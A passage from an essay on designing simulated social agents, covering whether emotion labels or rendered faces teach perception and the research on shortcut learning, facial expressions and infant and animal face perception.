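An agent with a social reward could develop a similar habit. If its inputs include its last action and last reward, it can learn to repeat whatever was just rewarded without looking at the caregiver's face. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a "copycat problem" in which agents that see a series of past observations learn to repeat the previous action. A rendered video could therefore contain this shortcut even if the designer doesn't add the last action as an input.

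Recent robot experiments show that a number can interfere with vision even when it isn't a copy of the answer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained robots from human demonstrations to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. Some policies received camera images together with numbers for the robot's own position, and others received only images. This is how often they succeeded in 30 attempts at each table height:

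| What the policy received | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and position numbers | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Images and position numbers, with random noise in the height during training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The position numbers contained nothing about the pen. But the table never moved during training, so the robot could use its own height alone to determine when to reach and grasp. Similarly, an agent in a simulated room could use the caregiver's position to determine when she was smiling if she always smiled in the same spot.

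One explanation, from Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, is that a few compact numbers reduce the training error faster than thousands of pixels do, so they dominate training and the visual part of the network learns less. Policies with both kinds of input did 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. To find out when the combined policies fell behind, the researchers let a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and replaced ten steps of its actions with those of a combined policy. This made little difference while the robot was moving steadily, but performance dropped noticeably when the robot had to locate something.

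The numbers were still useful. When the robot needed to look, Lu and colleagues weakened training of the part of the network that processed the numbers, and the policy combining numbers and vision then did better than vision alone. The choice of numbers can matter too. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that robots cope better with new settings when their position numbers are relative to the start of the episode.

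These policies were all trained on recordings, which makes some mistakes easier to learn. An agent that learns by trial and error would discover that blindly repeating an action doesn't always work. But it wouldn't learn that relying on a label is risky if the label never failed during training.

### When the agent may learn about footsteps anyway

A label for the present moment often isn't enough for planning. Suppose the caregiver sometimes brings a fresh battery. The label "caregiver in view" is 0 whether she is about to come in or has left for the day, but hearing footsteps helps tell the two apart. An agent that could prepare for her arrival would have a reason to learn about footsteps, just as Kamin's rats learned about the light when it carried new information.

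But that knowledge has to be useful in the training world. The pen-grasping robots also needed vision to cope with a different table, but many didn't learn to use it properly because the table in training was always the same height. So the caregiver would have to arrive at unpredictable times and through different doors.

Designers can also make the label less reliable. If it is wrong at random one time in ten, independently of the footsteps, the best linear fit gives the footsteps a weight of 0.28. The response to a caregiver behind the wall then rises from 0 to 0.31. If the label is always right but the simulator replaces it with 0 half the time, the response rises to 0.61.

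Hiding the label works less well if the agent also receives a flag that marks it as missing. A flexible network can then learn to use footsteps only when the flag is on. Footsteps would give 0.8 when the label is hidden, but still nothing when the label is 0. The agent would therefore miss the caregiver behind the wall unless the simulator hid the label at that moment.

In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, random hiding helped in both control tasks but in only one of the three Atari games. They did better by training a policy that could work with many subsets of its inputs, then trying the subsets in the game to see which led to high scores.

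A more promising reason for optimism is that some models have to predict all their input, whereas an ordinary classifier needs only enough information to choose between labels. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested generative classifiers, which learn what the images or texts for each label look like and then choose the label that best accounts for a new example. One test used photographs of birds, in which water birds mostly appeared against water and land birds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the generative classifier was 79.4% accurate and the ordinary one was 32.2% accurate.

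The generative models did better under changed conditions on all five benchmarks in the study. On a set of online comments, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy under ordinary conditions fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

This matters for Byrnes's proposal because the world model in his account learns by predicting what the agent will see and hear. Even if it also received a label, it would have to learn how footsteps relate to the caregiver, because the label can't predict the next sound. The footsteps example therefore describes a narrower failure, in which what the world model has learned doesn't activate the social drive. The agent might predict when the caregiver would come out from behind the wall, but have no social reaction to her until the label changed to 1.

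I think this is the most plausible version of the worry about labels for an agent with a good world model. A simple agent that only maps observations to actions would more likely not form the concept at all.

### Setting the label against the evidence

Ordinary tests can't distinguish these cases because the label and the other evidence usually agree. A cue-conflict test uses examples where they conflict. In a well-known example from Geirhos and colleagues, a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Standard image classifiers classify it as an elephant, so they rely more on texture than on shape.

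A researcher could do the same with the caregiver by setting the label by hand. These are the outputs of three versions of the linear predictor:

| Label | Footsteps | Trained with an exact label as input | Trained with a label that is right 90% of the time | Trained with the label only as teaching signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 | No | 1 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
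| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

The first two rows look much the same for all three. The last two show which cue each predictor relies on.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports tests like this on language models that can process sound, using a real social signal, the emotion in a person's voice. Some of the recordings contained neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in happy, angry or other emotional voices. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, identified the emotion in 34.0% of cases from the sound alone. Its accuracy fell to 19.8% when it also received a transcript, although the recording already contained the same words. The written words seem to have worked like a ready-made cue for "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

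These are 2025 models, but later work describes a similar bias. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) cites a study of four speech models whose judgements of emotion depended much more on the words than on the voice, even when they were prompted to ignore the words.

A model whose answer follows the words may still have detected the emotion in the voice. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined four audio models processing the same or nearly the same sentences in different tones of voice. They tested 11 combinations of model and task. In eight, they could read the right category, such as happy or sad, from the model's internal activity shortly before it answered. But in seven, the voice influenced the answer less than a written description of the tone did.

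Peng and Nuchged then changed the models' internal activity directly, which pushed the answers towards whichever emotion or tone the researchers chose. This biased the answers in general rather than correcting only the wrong ones. One of the four models had a different problem. Its audio component lost much of the emotional information before the language model received it.

A simulated agent that follows its label when cues conflict may likewise have learned a good deal about footsteps. Following the label is sensible if it was always right in training. To find out whether the agent has the concept, a researcher should therefore train a simple classifier on the agent's internal activity and see whether the classifier can detect the caregiver behind the wall.

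Another option is to remove the label permanently, keep training with the detector as the teaching signal, and count how many encounters the agent needs before it responds to footsteps. If it needs as many as a new agent, training with the label probably taught it little about footsteps.

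## Does rendering a face add information or only difficulty?

Replacing the label with a rendering of the caregiver's face forces an agent to learn what people look like, but it doesn't necessarily give the agent new information about how she feels. If the simulator draws her face from the label "happy" alone, even an agent with perfect vision could recover only that label.

### At most 2.81 bits

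Information theory makes this limit exact. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the caregiver's seven expressions are equally likely, finding out which one she has is worth log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits at the usual 8 bits per number, but it can supply at most 2.81 bits about her expression. The same limit applies to the mood behind the expression:

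I(mood; image) ≤ I(mood; label) ≤ 2.81 bits

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first step is the data-processing inequality, which holds because her mood affects the picture only through the label. Suppose pride and relief both produce the label "happy". The renderer draws from the same set of faces for both, so nobody could tell the two moods apart from the picture.

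The picture often carries less information than the limit. If surprised and frightened faces look identical from across the room, the maximum drops to 2.52 bits. If the caregiver turns her back half the time, whatever her mood, the average is at most 1.40 bits.

The renderer adds information of its own, such as the lamp's brightness and the camera's angle, but this nuisance variation can't help the agent read the character's mood. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), an essay on generative models, explains that the information a later step creates is irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain.

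A designer can get past the limit by showing evidence of the mood outside the face. If the caregiver walks faster when she is angry, or the camera shows the cup she has just dropped, the image may contain more information about her mood than the label does. The extra information comes from the walk and the cup, so drawing her face in more detail wouldn't add to it.

### Which difficulties are worth adding?

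The data-processing inequality doesn't account for how hard a picture is to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In the standard theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, even if the reader can't break the code and learns nothing. The paper therefore measures how much information a particular kind of model can extract, and by that measure decoding a message creates information.

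A label gives the agent the caregiver's mood directly, like a message that has already been decoded. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from data can make existing information more usable but can't add any. Rendering the mood as a face makes the information harder to use, because the agent has to learn to recover the mood from the picture. That difficulty is useful if the researcher wants to study perceptual learning, even when the picture contains nothing new about the mood.

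An agent can learn more from some kinds of difficulty than from others. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the random part of data from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Photographs of animals contain a lot of structure, but shuffling their pixels makes them very hard to predict and leaves almost nothing to learn. Similarly, heavy camera noise would make the caregiver's smile harder to see without helping the agent learn much about faces, whereas turning her head or moving the lamp produces regular changes that the agent can learn.

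A simple program can generate such structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce recognisable moving shapes, which a limited learner can study instead of simulating every square. An agent could likewise learn about shadows and heads from a renderer that can draw only seven expressions.

Finzi and colleagues suggest a rough measure of how much structure a model has learned, which is the area between its prediction error curve during training and the curve's final level. A researcher could use this to compare two renderers before training any social agent. However, a high score wouldn't guarantee that the model had learned anything about faces, because the structure might be in background details such as wallpaper.

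### When a face contains more than its label

Rendering adds information when the simulator draws the face from something that the label leaves out. Suppose the caregiver is happy half the time and sad half the time. She always smiles when happy, and smiles half the time when sad to hide her sadness. A label that records only whether she is smiling supplies, on average, 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to know her mood. If her forced smiles, unlike her real ones, leave her eyes unchanged and the renderer shows this, a good enough observer can get the whole bit.

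A designer could also encode the eyes as a number. A picture can't contain more information about the caregiver than the simulator's complete internal state, so rendering can add information only relative to a particular set of labels.

Continuous muscle movement is one source of extra information, since it can show a faint smile or a blend of surprise and fear that none of the seven labels fits. How much it adds depends on the emotion. In one set of coded faces, *NetFACS* found that raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a stretched mouth each predicted the others in surprise, while the movements in sadness varied more. Knowing which muscles moved would therefore add less to the label "surprised" than to the label "sad".

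The timing of an expression also matters. A smile can appear slowly or come and go abruptly, and surprise can turn into anger when the caregiver sees who dropped the cup. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) discusses a theory in which separate judgements about an event directly produce separate parts of an expression. A renderer based on this theory could show the caregiver noticing something unexpected before she decides whether she likes it.

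The designer of a rendered face has to invent many of its details. The *Supplemental Material* to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on facial expressions by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), explains that psychological theories are much less specific than an animator needs. The theories don't specify how fast each muscle should move or how the skin should wrinkle. An agent that learns to spot a forced smile may therefore have learned only one animator's idea of a forced smile.

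To learn what a caregiver is looking at, an agent needs to know both the direction of her gaze and what lies in that direction. If she is equally likely to look at any of eight objects, identifying the right one gives the agent 3 bits of information. Reading her eyes from pixels adds error. At three metres, an error of 5 degrees is about 26 centimetres, enough to confuse a cup with the phone beside it, so the agent may have to watch which one she reaches for. A symbolic agent with the gaze vector and the position of every object could calculate the target directly, so rendering the scene adds information only if the designer has left the objects out of the symbolic input.

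### What a voice adds

The same limit applies to a voice. If the simulator produces both the face and the voice from the label "happy", together they still supply at most 2.81 bits. But the voice can supply the label when the agent can't read the face. If the agent can read her face half the time and her voice half the time, independently, it gets the label three-quarters of the time, which raises the average from 1.40 bits to 2.11.

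The voice adds information beyond the label only if it depends on something the label doesn't encode. For example, pitch could vary with the caregiver's excitement, loudness with her distance from the listener, and rhythm with how tired she is. If she smiled but said "well done" in a flat, slow voice, the agent could then suspect that she wasn't very impressed.

The timing of the voice relative to the face can also be informative. A designer might start a real laugh and its smile together, but start a polite smile half a second after the words. An agent that gets one mood label per second would miss this delay. The designer could add the start time of each sound and movement to the labels, but they would then be more like an animation script than a description of mood.

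### What each kind of label assumes

The face and voice may also contain information that a particular kind of label can't record. Here are three common kinds, with invented numbers for the caregiver's smile:

| Kind of label | The smile | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression category | "Happy" | Every expression fits one of a few types | Blends, strength and different kinds of smile |
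| Facial-muscle codes | Cheeks raised 0.6, lip corners pulled 0.8 | The movements of the face are what matter | What the movements mean, and signs such as tears and blushing |
| Pleasantness and arousal | +0.8 and +0.4 | Two scales describe a feeling well enough | Differences between feelings such as anger and fear, which can both be unpleasant and intense |

Muscle codes imply the least about emotion. Barrett and colleagues list 30 movements from the Facial Action Coding System. If each could be on or off independently, the movements would supply up to 30 bits at a time, but real muscles constrain one another. For example, the system doesn't allow a dropped jaw and a stretched mouth at once.

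People have to learn to assign these codes, and expert coders reach a reliability of about 0.80 for individual movements. In a 2017 competition, programs that coded everyday pictures were less than 83% accurate. A simulator can avoid such errors because it already has the codes it used to move the face.

Pleasantness and arousal are properties of a feeling, so somebody has to decide what the caregiver feels before assigning the numbers. A category such as "happy" can describe either her face or her feelings. The difference matters because faces don't reliably show what people feel.

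### How closely do faces follow feelings?

Barrett and colleagues dispute the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic face from which others can tell what someone feels. A meta-analysis in their review combines 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 people. The strength of the predicted expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.31 on average, with averages for individual emotions from 0.06 to 0.45. People made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35%.

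Even a happy event doesn't guarantee a smile. The review describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and supposedly shows real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

To infer a feeling from a face, an agent also needs to know how often the same face appears *without* the feeling. Most studies don't report this. Suppose the caregiver is happy 20% of the time and smiles in 22% of her happy moments. If she also smiles in 5% of other moments, she is happy 52% of the times she smiles. If she smiles in 15% of other moments, that falls to 27%. Even in the better case, checking once whether she is smiling gives the agent an average of only 0.035 of the 0.72 bits it would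 need to be certain whether she is happy.

Later results are similar, but psychologists disagree about how to interpret them. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

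A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial link, because the effect is larger than 76% of those in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. Both descriptions can be accurate. A correlation of 0.30 is fairly large for that field, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is very little for an agent trying to read one caregiver's mood.

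Evidence that people across cultures share facial expressions also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to compare expressions with the situations in which they appeared. The study covered six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). The links between expressions and situations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary local customs, but it links them to situations such as weddings and sports events, not feelings, and a guest may smile at a wedding without being happy.

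Another defence is that a still face is only part of the signal. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that researchers should also consider gaze, voice, head and body movements, touch, and how all of these change over time. If they are right, the correlations are low partly because researchers measured so little of what people express. That supports rendering, provided the simulator gives the voice and body something to express.

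Recent studies suggest that the link depends a lot on who is expressing the emotion and how researchers measure it:

- In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, the strength of a player's feelings and expressions had a correlation of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. These correlations compare each player with themselves at other moments. By the players' own ratings, each extra point of intensity after a win roughly doubled the odds of a visible expression, and outside coders' ratings gave nearly the same result.
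- *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* compared the faces of people watching emotional films with the feelings they reported. Only three of 20 facial movements had a significant link to those feelings, and pulling up the lip corners wasn't one of them. With at most 29 people per film, the study could easily have missed weaker links.
- *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive faces. People also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

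The tennis result is the most encouraging for a simulated agent, which could spend thousands of hours with one caregiver. It might learn what that caregiver's smiles mean even if smiles are unreliable signals in general.

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes says he thinks the two camps disagree less than they seem to. He distinguishes innate behaviours, such as laughing and Duchenne smiling, from learned concepts, such as "anger", and thinks Ekman mostly writes about the behaviours and Barrett about the concepts. Situations and expressions are linked, but imperfectly, so each side can refute an extreme version of the other. Byrnes adds that you can infer something about a person's state of mind from a brief smile, but not what caused it, which may just be a pleasant memory from last week.

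Designers of simulated people often ignore this uncertainty. According to the review's supplement, they frequently convert simulated emotions into stereotypical facial movements, such as a scowl for anger and a wide-eyed gasp for fear. An agent trained on those faces would learn a much tighter link between emotion and expression than people show.

An agent trained on rendered faces might also learn the wrong expressions. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) asked people to rate pictures from the four most widely used sets of posed expressions. On average across the sets, people judged 68% of the angry faces and 60% of the frightened ones to be faking, compared with 7% of the happy ones. A renderer that copies these pictures could give the caregiver a convincing smile but unconvincing anger.

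### Three meanings of "happy"

Psychologists have no objective measure that reliably identifies one emotion and excludes the others. They rely on what people report, what observers judge, or what a situation ought to make someone feel. The designer of a simulator doesn't have this problem, because the simulated caregiver feels whatever the program specifies. The designer can therefore easily give the agent information that no observer could have.

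Dawel and colleagues complain that researchers confuse what a person feels, what the face shows and what an observer concludes. A simulator's label can mean any of these. Suppose the caregiver is annoyed with a guest but smiles politely, and the guest believes the smile:

| What "happy" refers to | Value | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Her inner state | 0 | Direct access to her feelings |
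| Her displayed expression | 1 | Perfect recognition of her face, but not of what is behind it |
| The guest's judgement | 1 | Someone else's interpretation, including the mistake |

The caregiver's 11 numbers already mix the first two, because they include both her expression and her emotion score. During the polite smile, the agent would receive "happy" = 1 and a score of perhaps −0.4, so it could detect every forced smile without learning anything about smiles. No animal can observe another's emotions this directly. The problem couldn't arise in the same way in Yoshida and Man's experiments, because the Partner's energy always fully determined the five-number expression.

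This could also ruin a comparison between labels and pixels. If the renderer uses only the seven expression values, the picture won't reflect the score of −0.4. The agent with labels will then respond better to the caregiver's real mood than the agent with a camera, however well the second one sees. A researcher might blame the second agent's vision when the picture lacked the information. The designer could make the comparison fair by removing the score from the labels or letting it affect the drawn face.

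The approving-look reward also depends on what the label means. A polite smile gets the full reward only because the reward uses the displayed expression. If it used the inner state, the same smile would get nothing, and if polite and sincere smiles looked identical, the agent couldn't tell from her face which one would be rewarded. If it used an observer's judgement, a polite smile would be rewarded whenever the observer thought it was sincere. That might be closest to how a person would react, but Byrnes's circuit responds to what the agent *itself* believes, and none of the three labels supplies that.

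An observer's judgement is also easy to mistake for the truth. Dawel and colleagues point out that people agree about which emotions emoticons show, even though emoticons don't feel anything. So if nearly all volunteers choose "happy" for a simulation's rendered faces, their agreement doesn't establish that the simulation displays happiness accurately.

The simulator should therefore store the three values separately and let them differ. The designer could make the caregiver smile politely a tenth of the times she is annoyed, draw her face from the displayed expression, and keep her inner state in the researcher's log. If the agent still reacted differently to her polite and sincere smiles, the researcher could look for the clue it used, such as the guest in the room. If there was no such clue, her inner state must have leaked into the agent's inputs or reward.

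## What do infants and animals learn from seeing faces?

The worry that labels let an agent skip perceptual learning matters only if babies have to learn to recognise social signals. If they could recognise a smile at birth, a "happy" label would be a fair stand-in for that innate ability, but if they need months of looking at people first, the label replaces that experience. Psychologists have investigated this by testing babies in their first hour of life and by studying monkeys and people who spent their early lives without seeing faces.

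### Faces in the first hour

*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975) reports that 40 newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow scrambled faces or a blank shape. They had had little chance to learn what faces look like, because the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks.

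Psychologists largely ignored this result. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, suggest that it was too hard to explain. Other experiments had found that two-month-olds prefer faces and one-month-olds don't, which looked like ordinary learning. It wasn't obvious why a preference present nine minutes after birth would disappear by one month and return by two.

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. The experimenter held a white head shape about 20 centimetres from the baby and moved it slowly to one side, without knowing which picture was on the front. The babies' eyes followed a blank shape through 21 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 and a face through 48, so adding any pattern made more difference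 than arranging it as a face.

At a second hospital, the team showed 41 newborns pictures that included a pattern of three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be. The babies followed a proper face further than the upside-down pattern or a face with its features in the wrong places. But the difference between the face and the upright pattern wasn't statistically significant, so a newborn's idea of a face may be no more detailed than three blobs.

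Sceptics doubt that newborns have any idea of a face, because newborns see poorly and like large patterns with strong contrast, such as faces. Kleiner tested this in 1987 with a pattern that had the same contrast as a drawn face at every scale, but with the edges rearranged so that it no longer looked like a face. Newborns looked at the drawn face 69% of the time. Morton and Johnson take this as evidence for a built-in face template, although Kleiner drew a different conclusion from the same data. Morton and Johnson also found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted babies far more than a face did.

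Another suggestion is that newborns prefer any pattern with more detail in its upper half. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes newborns who preferred top-heavy geometric patterns, a preference that disappeared by three months. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that brain recordings from newborns show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that symmetry, the outline of the head and whether the features are darker than the skin also matter. Explaining the preference without a face detector would require several separate filters that together behave much like one. At least one later experiment did not find that newborns follow faces further than other patterns, though the babies could tell the two apart.

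### Eyes that look back

Newborns also seem to prefer faces that look at them. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002) showed pairs of face pictures to babies aged two to five days, with one face looking straight at the baby and the other looking away. The babies turned to the direct gaze 17.8 times on average and to the averted gaze 12.7 times, and all but two looked longer at the direct gaze.

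Later experiments replicated the preference but found that newborns show it only when the face is upright and the head points straight at them. In *Mechanisms of Eye Gaze Perception during Infancy*, Farroni, Johnson and Csibra (2004) found that four-month-olds' brains responded more strongly to direct gaze even when the head was turned 45 degrees, but not when the face was upside down.

A gaze vector works at any head angle, so the newborns' limits are another reason to give an instinct circuit a yes-or-no label for eye contact instead.

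Eye contact may also help babies learn to recognise people. In Farroni (2011), *Direct gaze may modulate face recognition in newborns*, babies recognised a face they had seen before if it had looked at them, but not if it had looked away, though this depended on which face the experimenters used. *Premises of social cognition* describes a similar result with 32 newborns and a "faraway" gaze, in which the irises stay in the same position but the person isn't looking at the baby.

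Some babies apparently develop even the simple preference for direct gaze only after birth. In *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, infants at high risk of autism spent 47% of their looking time on the direct gaze as newborns and 58% at four months.

### A crude bias and a good learner

To find out why the preference for faces seemed to disappear at one month, Johnson, Morton and their colleagues gave older babies two tasks. In one, a chair slowly rotated the baby, who had to keep turning to see a picture. In the other, the picture stayed straight ahead and the researchers timed how long the baby looked at it.

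| Age | Keeps turning towards a face more than other patterns | Looks longer at a face straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 weeks | Yes | No |
| About 10 weeks | No | Yes |
| About 19 weeks | No | No, unless its features move |

The first preference for faces was fading within the youngest group. Babies aged 23 to 30 days turned further to follow a face than to follow scrambled features, but those aged 34 to 43 days didn't.

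Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two separate mechanisms. CONSPEC is a rough innate template that turns the baby towards faces at the edge of its vision. It probably depends on older parts of the brain below the cortex, and its influence fades in the second month. CONLERN is the mechanism that learns what people look like. In babies, it may be an ordinary learning system that becomes good at faces only because CONSPEC keeps turning the baby towards them.

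Some of this learning is very fast. In one experiment that Morton and Johnson describe, babies less than two days old on average spent 60% of their looking time on their mother's face and the rest on a similar-looking stranger's. In another experiment, one-month-olds showed no preference for their mothers in profile, so the younger babies probably recognised their mother's hair or the outline of her head.

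Babies also get a lot of practice seeing faces. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that head cameras worn by babies under three months had faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet and with both eyes visible. For a baby awake eight hours a day, that adds up to about 180 hours of close-up faces in three months. Near the first birthday, the figure falls to about six minutes an hour, and other people's hands appear much more often.

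What babies learn depends on which faces they see. In an experiment described in Scientific American, six-month-olds looked longer at new faces than at familiar ones, whether the faces were human or monkey. Nine-month-olds and adults did so only for human faces. Babies who see monkey faces between six and nine months are better at telling monkeys apart afterwards, so lack of practice seems to cause the loss of this ability.

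It is less clear how the template helps the learner. It might only steer the eyes, so that faces make up most of what the baby learns from. Or it might send an internal "learn now" signal whenever a face appears, as the mother detector does in Byrnes's gosling sketch. Morton and Johnson couldn't rule out either possibility. To test the first in a simulation, the agent needs a movable camera and a detector that turns it towards anything with three blobs. To test the second, the detector has to train a predictor. A "face in view" = 1 flag that goes only into the policy's observation neither turns the camera nor trains a predictor.

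### Chicks and red boxes

The two parts are easier to separate in birds. Imprinting is best known from the goslings that followed Konrad Lorenz as if he were their mother, but much of the laboratory evidence comes from chicks. A newly hatched chick will become attached to a red box or a rotating light if that is what it sees. Yet chicks hatched and raised in the dark prefer a stuffed hen to less natural objects, without having seen either before. Morton and Johnson report that this preference depends on the features of the head and neck being in the right places, but that chicks are equally attracted to the head of another species of about the same size.

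One small region of the chick's forebrain is essential for the learned attachment. Chicks with damage to this region never become attached to a particular object, or lose the attachment if they already have one. They still approach the hen, so the innate preference doesn't depend on the learning. But a chick with only the innate preference can't tell its own mother from another hen.

Chicks can still imprint on artificial objects even after the innate preference has appeared. The preference may help to correct this mistake, since an attachment to an artificial object is easier to reverse than an attachment to a hen.

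Imprinting also seems to differ from learning by reward. In one experiment, some chicks could press a pedal to make a red box appear, while others saw the box whenever a paired chick pressed. Both groups became equally attached to the box. A simulated agent that learned what its caregiver looked like only from rewards for its own actions would learn differently from these chicks.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded from single neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons responded strongly to three marks arranged like a face, and much less to the same marks upside down or in an asymmetrical pattern. This is good evidence that, at least in chicks, the brain can contain a face detector before the animal has seen a face.

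### Monkeys without faces

If the template only starts the development of face perception, an animal that never sees a face should have trouble completing it. Two groups of researchers raised monkeys without letting them see faces and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes ten infant monkeys kept from seeing any face for 6, 12 or 24 months. It reports that the monkeys then preferred photographs of faces to other pictures and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. Each monkey then spent a month seeing either human faces or monkey faces. Afterwards it could tell apart only faces of the species it had seen, and it had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. General face perception seemed to survive the deprivation, while the first month of seeing faces narrowed it,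 as happens in human babies.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques whose carers wore welders' masks to hide their faces. The monkeys had toys, soft moving surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Normal macaques develop face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, over their first five or six months. In the deprived monkeys, these patches were weak, inconsistent or missing. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes developed in the usual places, and their basic map of the visual field was normal.

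The researchers also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures with both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Caretakers had fed and played with the deprived monkeys by hand, so these monkeys had good reason to find hands interesting. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their lives.

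They also dispute Sugita's result. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, but neither that difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. This weakens the evidence for an innate preference but, with only ten monkeys, doesn't rule one out.

The later study also has a gap, because the deprived monkeys didn't see test pictures with faces until they were at least 90 days old. Human babies lose their early tendency to turn towards faces in the second month, so a similar tendency in macaques could have come and gone before anybody tested for it. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that an innate detector might be outside the cortex, in which case we could learn nothing about it from the missing patches. They also point out that the normal monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, so something else must have drawn their attention.

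*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review that discusses the same monkeys, reports that their face regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals, even after they began seeing faces. Yet all three joined groups of other young monkeys and, according to Arcaro and colleagues, integrated normally. Their paper gives no measurements of the monkeys' social behaviour, so the monkeys may have had subtler problems. Still, they evidently didn't need normal face patches to want company or get along with others.

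### People who first saw clearly at a few months old

Some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes, which let in light but no patterns. Surgeons usually remove them within months, and the children then see faces every day. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested people more than nine years after their sight had begun, at two to six months of age. They had no trouble telling apart faces with differently shaped features, but they were severely impaired when the faces differed only in spacing, such as the distance between the eyes.

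The patients did well on a similar task with geometric patterns, so the problem wasn't simply poor eyesight. In later tests, such patients also judged spacing normally in monkey faces and houses. Two months without patterned vision was enough to cause the lasting deficit with human faces. The related ability to take in a face as a whole is also abnormal in childhood but may recover in adulthood.

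The timing is odd because two-month-olds can't judge the spacing of facial features well, and that skill keeps improving into adolescence. Early sight seems to prepare the brain for learning that happens much later, so a child who misses early visual experience can lose an ability before any test could detect it.

Early visual deprivation impairs other abilities much less. In *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face detection*, Mondloch, Segalowitz and colleagues found that patients aged 9 to 20 were as fast and accurate as other people at spotting a face in pictures made of black and white patches. Patients can also match facial expressions across different people, which is closer to what an agent would need to recognise an approving look. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* lists telling faces from other things among the abilities that tend to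 survive even longer blindness.

*Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes newly sighted people, treated for cataracts, who work out where someone is looking from the turn of the head and the direction of the voice, and rely less on the eyes. An agent could similarly pass a gaze-following test without having learned to read eyes.

### Children born blind

Children blind from birth provide the best test of the strongest claim, that a child must see faces to develop socially, because they never see a smile or follow a glance.

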